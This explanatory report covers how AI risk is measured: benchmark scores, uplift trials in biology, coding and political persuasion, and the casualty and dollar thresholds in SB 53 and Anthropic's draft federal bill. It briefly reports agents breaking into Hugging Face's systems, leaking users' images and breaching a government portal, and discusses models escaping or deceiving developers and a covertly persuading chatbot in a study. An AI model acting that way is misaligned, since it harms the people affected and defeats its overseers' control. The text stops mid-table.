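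The virology scores show only that the model did better than the experts on this test. They don't show that it is 2.6 times as good a virologist, or what a person could do with its help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a different model, says the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam answered only the 107 of 279 questions that have no images, so its score isn't comparable with the two in the table. The report adds that the human score on a related test about human pathogens comes from questions matched to each expert, not from the whole test.

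These results seem contradictory because human abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who could do 49 of those 50 physics calculations could almost certainly also read a chart and ask a client what he meant. Models learn differently. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, and is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program could score every task in METR's original set, so the early time horizons were measured on the kind of work that suits this training.

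METR has since added tasks that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the November update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at judgment tasks too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

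An AI system's weaknesses can be narrow. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Both jobs are part of the same profession, and an outsider would probably not have guessed which one the agents could do.

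Small weaknesses add up over a long project. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it completes the whole project correctly only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A human expert might be no better at any single step but complete more projects correctly, because she notices when something looks wrong and goes back to fix it.

This may be part of why models with strong test scores don't yet make good employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the organization's standard for employees.

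A labor ministry should give that result more weight than the physics scores, because an employer usually needs someone who can do the whole job. The result should reassure a security agency less, because an attacker may need only one skill from a model, such as finding a flaw in a browser, and can supply the judgment himself.

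## What does an uplift figure say?

An uplift figure compares the results of two groups of people who attempt the same task, one with access to a model and one without. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, and the groups are large enough, the model is the likely cause of any difference.

"Without the model" can mean several things. Suppose 2 percent of people succeed at a task with no help, 4 percent with an internet search, 5 percent with last year's model and 6 percent with a new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with no help, but raises it by only half compared with an internet search and by a fifth compared with last year's model. A company or a campaigner could accurately quote whichever of these comparisons suited them.

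In its trials on planning biological attacks, Anthropic compares the model with the internet, because that is the easiest alternative for most people to use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people use "uplift" for both harmful and beneficial gains. It recommends that researchers instead name the AI system, outcome, population and comparison. A bare figure such as "2.5× uplift" leaves out all four.

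### Four ways to state one result

If 2 percent of people succeed without a model and 5 percent succeed with it, a report can describe the change in at least four ways. The second column shows the same four descriptions for a rise from 40 to 43 percent.

| Measure | From 2% to 5% | From 40% to 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 3 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Ratio | 2.5 times | 1.075 times |
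| Relative increase | 150% | 7.5% |
| Attempts per extra success | 33 | 33 |

The difference shows how many more attempts will succeed, and the last row is its reciprocal (1 ÷ 0.03). The ratio shows how much the model multiplies each person's chance of success. The ratio has a ceiling because nobody can succeed more than 100 percent of the time. If the starting success rate is 40 percent, the ratio can't exceed 2.5.

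Ratios are also very sensitive to small errors when the starting rate is low. If the true rate without the model were 1 percent instead of 2, the ratio in the first column would double to 5, while the difference would rise only from 3 points to 4.

### Why rare outcomes need large trials

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and two succeed without the model and five with it. The ratio of success rates is 2.5, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 12.6, so the result is compatible with the model halving people's chances of success or multiplying them by twelve. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 1.5 and 4.2.

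A researcher can estimate the necessary size in advance. If p is the success rate without the model and q the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a model that always multiplies the success rate by 2.5, the formula gives these sample sizes.

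| Success without and with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | About 36 |
| 2% and 5% | About 585 |
| 0.2% and 0.5% | About 6,070 |

Success at anything close to building a weapon is presumably rare, and recruiting 12,000 people to attempt it is unrealistic. Researchers therefore measure something more common, such as marks for a written plan. This gives them a usable number from a small group, but the number only measures how good the plans are.

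### Trials in biology

Such trials were unusual until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders from the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

Three larger studies followed in 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. (LLM stands for large language model.) In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model by having 527 people with little scientific training write attack plans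 in one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

Only one of the three involved physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and counted how many completed a core set of tasks relevant to producing a virus.

| Trial | People | What the researchers measured | Internet only | With models | Uplift (95% interval) |
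|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Average mark for a written plan | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on computer-based problems | | | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 | Experts' ratings of written plans | | | Below the study's threshold |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completion of the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |

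The percentages in Anthropic's trial are scores for the quality of each plan, so a score of 63 percent does not mean a plan has a 63 percent chance of working. Every participant made at least one critical error, with or without Claude. If Anthropic had counted only plans free of such errors, both groups would have scored zero and it could not have calculated a ratio between them.

The 2.53 ratio is also imprecise. If the ±13 points mark the range of plausible averages for each group, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), though the two averages are unlikely to be at opposite extremes.

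Small trials can make it hard even to rank models. The Opus 4.6 group in the Mythos Preview trial averaged 6.6 critical errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had only three. With ten people using each model, chance may also have contributed to the difference.

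Gupta and colleagues set a stricter rule for calling an effect material. The improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10 percent of the rating scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this rule. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model fell below the threshold in a retest.

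In biology, the graders judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19 percent of the plans written with its help, yet the study found no material uplift. A model can give expert-level instruction and still add little to what people can find for themselves. An earlier RAND study with 15 teams and models from 2023, which Gupta and colleagues summarize, also found no significant difference in the quality of biological attack plans.

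### Why the laboratory gave a different answer

In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with only the internet. With two more successes in the first group, models would have appeared to help rather than hinder. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they saw, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

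So the trial can't rule out that models doubled people's chances. Its other results suggest some benefit. On the most commonly completed core task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

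That is still well below the 4.16 times that Zhang and colleagues found for tasks done on a computer. The two intervals don't quite overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Scoring probably explains part of it, because a written answer can earn partial credit, while a laboratory procedure that fails at the last step counts as a failure.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled to ask the right questions or notice wrong answers, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 percent of the people with models never gave the model a photograph of their work. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, a sign that the user can limit the result.

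But the advice itself was often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat records and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND. They focused on one task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people with models had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them, or 21 percent, then managed the physical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have succeeded, which puts the success rate at the physical work as high as 41 percent.

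When the trial took place, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR 2026). The trial is good evidence that models with high test scores didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the models people use now, because models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

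### Uplift in software and politics

The same kind of comparison works for ordinary jobs. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, when it had actually added 19 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80.

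AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19 percent figure is no guide to what programmers would gain today. The participants' misjudgment of their own speed will stay relevant for longer. Although they were experienced and knew the work well, they got the direction of the effect wrong, so a survey asking them how much AI had helped would have reported a sizable uplift.

In politics, the person who gains an ability from a chatbot may be the one who controls it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it found an opening in the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation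 with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The covert version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

Exposure accounts for some of the gap. Only 60 percent of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned the policy, even after the researchers altered the platform to encourage talk about economics. But if the other 40 percent were unaffected, the shift among those who saw an argument was still less than 2 points. Timing may also matter, because the open conversation came immediately before the final questions, while some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. In a side experiment about social media, Velez and colleagues found that an initial effect had shrunk by about 40 percent after three weeks.

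An official could honestly quote either number. The 21-point figure measures the effect once someone starts a persuasive conversation, while the 1-point figure measures the effect when a company changes its chatbot and lets people use it as they like. Most security trials resemble the first case because researchers recruit people and assign them the dangerous task, so the results apply to people who are already attempting it.

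### From uplift to risk

An uplift trial can't measure how many people will attempt an attack. If ten people a year make a serious attempt, the model that raises the chance of success from 2 to 5 percent would increase successful attacks from one every five years to one every two. If one person a decade makes an attempt, the increase would be from one every 500 years to one every 200. The ratio is 2.5 in both cases, but only the first would alarm most governments. The model could also change the number of attempts. If it doubled them by making an attack look more feasible, the expected number of successful attacks would rise fivefold.

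Other obstacles, such as getting materials, can reduce the effect. If the people whose plans improve most are also the most likely to fail later, a model that multiplies the number of good plans by 2.5 will multiply the number of attacks by less. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to handle this by breaking a scenario into steps. Analysts first estimate every step without AI, relying heavily on historical frequencies and expert advice, and then estimate how much AI adds.

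In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a 5-fold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Nobody can safely test this judgment, but it suggests that they expected other barriers to block much of the uplift's effect. A doubling also means little without the starting risk, because doubling an annual risk of 1 in 100 adds a hundred times as much as doubling a risk of 1 in 10,000.

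These gaps make a ratio an awkward basis for a safety limit. For its 2025 trial, Anthropic decided that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. But the group without Claude averaged 25 percent, so even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high, and no model could have reached the upper limit. The company had an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the plain difference between the groups, no model could have reached it either, because the difference could not exceed 0.75.

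Opus 4's 2.53 was also below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it close enough that the company could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That was sensible given the size of the groups.

A limit stated as a difference has the opposite weakness. Under the Amazon study's 10 percent rule, a rise from 2 to 5 percent would not count but a rise from 40 to 50 percent would, even though the first multiplies successful attacks by 2.5 and the second by only 1.25. For a rare and catastrophic outcome, the ratio is the better warning if the trial is large enough to measure it. Ratios may also apply better outside the trial. If the test is easier than real life to the same degree for both groups, both success rates will be too high, but the ratio between them could still be about right.

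By September 2026, Anthropic was relying largely on experts' opinions. For Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which stands for saving an expert meaningful time. One of the chemists gave it 0, while two others compared it to a knowledgeable expert. Such ratings are quick to collect and can cover kinds of help that a trial would miss. However, the programmers in METR's trial also believed, wrongly, that AI was saving them time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to do more evaluations with human participants, and the unreliability of self-reports is a good reason to include comparison groups.

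### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Regulators and developers often ask how much risk one more model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines this *marginal risk* as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline.

The argument for judging models this way is that if criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or a rival's chatbot, withholding a new model protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of it. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They want it expressed in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. The approach doesn't work for dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control, because there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

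Critics reply that the baseline moves. A rule might let a company release any model that raises attackers' success rate by less than 50 percent compared with the models already available. If each new model raises it by 30 percent, every one passes. A success rate that starts at 2 percent would reach 7.4 percent after five releases and 27.6 percent after ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this "a slippery slope" and objects to it especially for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them.

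Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of baseline matters. Compared with the internet, Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.53 times and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times. If the two trials were comparable, Opus 4 was only about 1.65 times as helpful as Sonnet 3.7. That figure sounds much less worrying than 2.53, though it describes the same model and users.

Competition can make the problem worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies are allowed to take their rivals' expected models into account, each could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers have no common baseline and that some compare themselves with competitors' models.

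A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic says it measures biological uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. But people who still work that way are hard to find, and the comparison will become more artificial each year. Hong and colleagues had to use firewalls to keep AI-written answers out of their control group's search results, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI to help with the study.

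A fixed baseline also can't show whether withholding a particular model would make anyone safer, so a developer deciding whether to release it needs the marginal figure. But someone has to track the total, and governments are better placed to do that than competing companies. An agency that saw only marginal figures could approve all ten releases in the example, each for a good reason, without noticing that an attacker's chance of success had risen from 1 in 50 to more than 1 in 4.

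## Why $1 billion and 50 casualties?

An uplift figure describes how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, but a law about catastrophes also has to define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. American lawmakers have mostly settled on more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. They left almost no record of how they chose those figures.

### From $500 million to $1 billion

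California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill didn't define "mass casualties" or explain the dollar figure.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of that draft, says that with such a high threshold "only the most dire situations are captured". This is a reason for a high threshold, but it would justify 80 or 300 casualties just as well as 100. New York's legislature had passed almost the same figures a month earlier in the RAISE Act, so California may have borrowed them.

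By September, the casualty figure had fallen from 100 to 50, while the dollar figure hadn't changed. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, which narrowed the bill. The lower casualty figure isn't on the list and wouldn't fit there, because it widened the bill. It may have been a concession to the bill's supporters, but the committee recorded no reason for it.

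Two less visible edits mattered at least as much. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law counts only a single incident. The July draft also covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the enacted text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If criminals used a model to help carry out an attack that caused $5 billion in damage, five times the threshold, the loss would probably fall outside the definition.

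| Text | Casualties (killed or seriously injured) | Damage | What the figures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Define harms a developer must take care to prevent |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Define risks to plan for and incidents to report |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | The same |
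| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Limit when the government can block a model |

New York has since amended the RAISE Act to follow California's definition, including the figure of 50.

### One number, three jobs

In SB 53, the damage figures mainly define which risks a large developer's published framework has to cover. The exact number makes little difference here, because a company preparing for an attack that could kill 60 people will take most of the same precautions against one that could kill 40.

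The figures also help determine which incidents a developer must report to the state within 15 days, and here the exact number matters more. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if anyone is hurt, even slightly. If nobody is hurt, the developer generally has to report property damage only if it exceeds $1 billion. An escaped model could therefore cause $900 million in damage without the developer having to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk. The July draft would have required a report for any property damage after a loss of control.

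Anthropic's draft federal bill used the figures for a third purpose, to limit when the government could stop a company from releasing or using a model. An error matters most here, because if the threshold is too high, officials may be unable to stop the release of a model that they expect to kill people. In a planning rule, a threshold that is too high may let a company leave a risk out of a document, but the company can still choose to guard against that risk.

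### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above either damage figure. The harm also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

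Within days, headlines presented the casualty figure as a number of deaths that Anthropic considered acceptable. The bluntest was Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' charge that the draft would let technology companies dictate "acceptable body counts". The headline of Wilkins's *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (2026) mentioned only killing more than 50 people. This made the threshold sound harder to meet than it was, since 51 serious injuries or $1.1 billion in damage would also have been enough. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) made it sound easier to meet by referring to "killing or injuring" more than 50 people, without the word "seriously". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*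 (2026) stated both tests correctly in its headline.

The draft's threshold applied to a forecast, so the government didn't have to wait until 50 people had died. As the consultant Neely (2026) points out in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, a threshold for using a power doesn't imply approval of everything below it. For example, a building code that requires sprinklers only above a certain height doesn't imply that fires in shorter buildings are acceptable.

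Still, the headlines had some basis. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. If officials expected a model to kill 30 people, they might have had no way to take it off the market, although the victims' families could have sued afterward.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. He added that the threshold didn't absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his response at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

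He was right about where the figures came from, but California uses them differently. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and the draft replaced "material" with "imminent", which is much harder to prove. California's figures also never limited the state's power to stop a model. Cimino's assurance about other tools is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspensions by other agencies, although he said export controls and national security powers would remain.

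The more detailed criticism was mostly about the blocking power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

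Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, though he thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security and on models that escape containment. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, but only Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

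Cimino compared the proposed court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it in court.

Changing the number would have answered few of these objections. If Anthropic had cut its threshold to five casualties or $100 million, Commerce would still have had to persuade a court that the danger was imminent. Letting Commerce suspend a model for two weeks while a court considered the case would have addressed much of Mowshowitz's complaint, even with the threshold still at 50.

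Some critics objected to the number itself. Mowshowitz considers the threshold too high and says it was always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted it lower, and the industry, which wanted it higher. He thinks the politics have changed because people can now point to real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's secure systems in that attack.

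### Does the law put a price on a life?

Dividing $1 billion by 50 casualties gives $20 million per casualty. The July draft used 100 casualties, which gives $10 million each. US agencies use a similar figure, called the *value of a statistical life*, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

The value comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars.

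At those values, $1 billion is equivalent to 73 to 87 deaths. The July draft's casualty threshold was higher than that, and the final law's is lower. If legislators had wanted the dollar and casualty tests to be equally strict about deaths, they would have chosen a number between 50 and 100.

There is no sign that the two thresholds were meant to be equivalent. Meeting either one is enough, and harms of different kinds are not added together. An accident that killed 40 people and caused $900 million in damage would cross neither threshold, though the total harm would be about $1.4 billion using the Transportation Department's value for each death. The theft of $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency would cross the dollar threshold even if nobody were hurt.

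Including injuries widens the gap between the tests. The Transportation Department values preventing a "serious" injury at 10.5 percent of a life, or about $1.4 million. At that rate, preventing 51 serious injuries is worth about $73 million, less than a tenth of the dollar threshold. California's courts may define a serious injury differently, but under any likely definition the law is far stricter about physical harm than about financial loss. That seems reasonable, since insurance can pay to replace most property.

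### How large is $1 billion?

Several recent computer failures and attacks have cost more than $1 billion.

| Incident | Estimated loss | Who made the estimate and what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017 | More than $10 billion | The White House; total damage |
| Faulty CrowdStrike software update, 2024 (an accident) | $5.4 billion | The insurer Parametrix; direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
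| Attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payments company, 2024 | $3.1 billion | Its owner, UnitedHealth; the group's own costs |
| Attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion, about $2.5 billion | Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre; the British economy |
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | The FBI; assets stolen |

These are among the largest cases on record, and the great majority of cyberattacks cost far less. But even without frontier AI, insurers and governments already deal with a $1 billion loss every year or two. SB 1047's $500 million threshold would have covered more such incidents.

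The two thresholds describe very different disasters, at least for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks have repeatedly caused $1 billion in damage, but no single attack is known to have killed 50 people.

Most of these losses might not count under SB 53 even if AI had been involved. People directed the attacks, so a model that assisted the attackers wouldn't have met the requirement that the model act without human oversight. The law also counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". UnitedHealth's costs came largely from responding to the attack and losing business, and a court would have to decide how much of that counted as property damage or loss.

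### What is hard to count

Even after a disaster, people may disagree about whether the AI caused it. SB 53 requires that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that New York's RAISE Act originally set a narrower standard, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a terrorist used a chatbot to correct one step in a recipe for a weapon, the chatbot might have contributed materially, but the attack would hardly have been a probable consequence of releasing it.

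SB 53 excludes information that is available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". In effect, this sets a baseline for uplift. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions but not a rival's chatbot that gives them, so the baseline doesn't rise each time another company releases a stronger model.

Deaths can be hard to attribute too. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, with hospitals that weren't. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range includes 50, but the deaths came from many separate attacks, and nobody can identify which patients would otherwise have lived.

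Counting indirect losses can determine whether an incident crosses the $1 billion threshold. In the quarter after it was attacked in 2025, Jaguar Land Rover reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack, about 25% of the threshold. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's figure was almost ten times as large, or about two and a half times the threshold, because it also covered lost production and the losses of suppliers and dealers.

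SB 53 does not count losses in share value toward the $1 billion threshold. If it did, bad news alone could push losses past the threshold, since a 0.1 percent fall in the share price of a $3 trillion company erases $3 billion.

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up slowly. If an AI system ran a scam on its own and took $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, the July draft would have counted the $1.2 billion total as one scheme. Under the final law, the developer could argue that these were 200,000 separate incidents. The threshold could miss a great deal of harm, because large totals often consist of small losses. In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime center, in about 860,000 complaints.

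Inflation lowers the dollar threshold in real terms but not the casualty threshold. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys today. Official values of a statistical life rise with prices and incomes. If the Transportation Department's value grows by 4 percent a year, it will reach $20 million around 2034, and 50 deaths will then be valued at $1 billion, the same as the damage threshold.

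Other harms have no obvious dollar value. LawAI reports that OpenAI's agents also leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a nonpublic Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The cost of the investigation and repairs would be a poor measure of what was wrong with either event. Cost would also be a poor measure of a model's escape from its developer when the model hasn't yet done any damage.

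### Forecasting a loss that hasn't happened

A company that plans for catastrophic risk, or an official who wants to block a model, has to estimate the damage in advance. Insurers do this for hurricanes and cyberattacks by imagining an event, estimating who is exposed to it, and working out what each victim would lose. For an attack on a widely used program, a simple version is

loss = firms using it × share hit × days of disruption × cost per day

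If 20,000 firms use the program and an attack disrupts 10 percent of them for five days, at $100,000 a day each, the loss is $1 billion. But the last three inputs are guesses. If each could be half or double its estimate, the loss could be from $125 million to $8 billion.

Analysts therefore run thousands of simulations with different inputs and report the chance that the loss will exceed a given amount. A common assumption is that losses follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are moderate and a few are enormous. The chance that a loss exceeds a threshold T is then

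P = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / σ)

Here m is the median loss, σ measures how widely losses vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives results for attacks with a median loss of $300 million.

| Spread (σ) | About two-thirds of losses are within | Chance of more than $500 million | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | a factor of 2.7 of the median | 30% | 11% |
| 1.5 | a factor of 4.5 | 37% | 21% |
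| 2.0 | a factor of 7.4 | 40% | 27% |

The chance of crossing $1 billion more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the typical attack is the same. The spread is also the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on rare, very large events. Hurricane modelers have more than a century of storm records, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. Attackers, unlike storms, also change their methods when defenses improve.

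These percentages assume that an attack takes place. If there is a 1-in-20 chance of one each year and σ is 1.5, the annual chance of a loss above $1 billion is about 1 percent. A new model that doubled the chance of an attack would add another percentage point. SB 53 doesn't specify whether that is a "material" risk, so one company could treat it as catastrophic while another with the same forecast left it out of its plans.

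After a disaster, investigators can replace most of these guesses with bills and death certificates, but this takes time. About eight weeks after the attack on Change Healthcare, UnitedHealth first estimated that it would lose at most $1.6 billion. By the following January, the figure had nearly doubled. A developer in a similar position might not know within the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting whether the damage would pass $1 billion.

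Damage figures therefore work best in rules on liability. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to focus SB 1047 on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" (quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*). In a liability case, a court could add up the losses. But a company may be unable to pay for a large enough catastrophe, and compensation doesn't bring back the dead. Even Newsom wrote when he vetoed SB 1047 that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

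Anthropic's 2026 draft used the same kind of figure for a harder decision. A judge deciding whether to block an unreleased model would have no losses to add up and perhaps no known attacker. The judge would have to decide, mostly from test results, whether a high score in virology or hacking made more than 50 casualties imminent.

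## How do company safety frameworks turn these measures into limits?

An AI developer has to decide, usually several times, whether a model is safe enough to keep building or to release. Most leading developers have published a *frontier safety framework* for these decisions, which explains how they will test their strongest models and act on the results.

The company imagines a severe harm, such as terrorists releasing a virus that kills thousands of people, and asks what has prevented it so far. If the main obstacle is that few people know how to make such a virus, a model becomes dangerous once it can teach others how. The company calls this ability a *capability threshold* and chooses tests that a model should fail unless it is close to having it. The framework sets out what the company will do when a model passes those tests. Usually the company adds safeguards, such as filters that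 block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's parameters, but it may stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in 8 of the 12 company policies it compared.

### The latest thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would change its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

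| Company | Biological threshold | AI-research threshold | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
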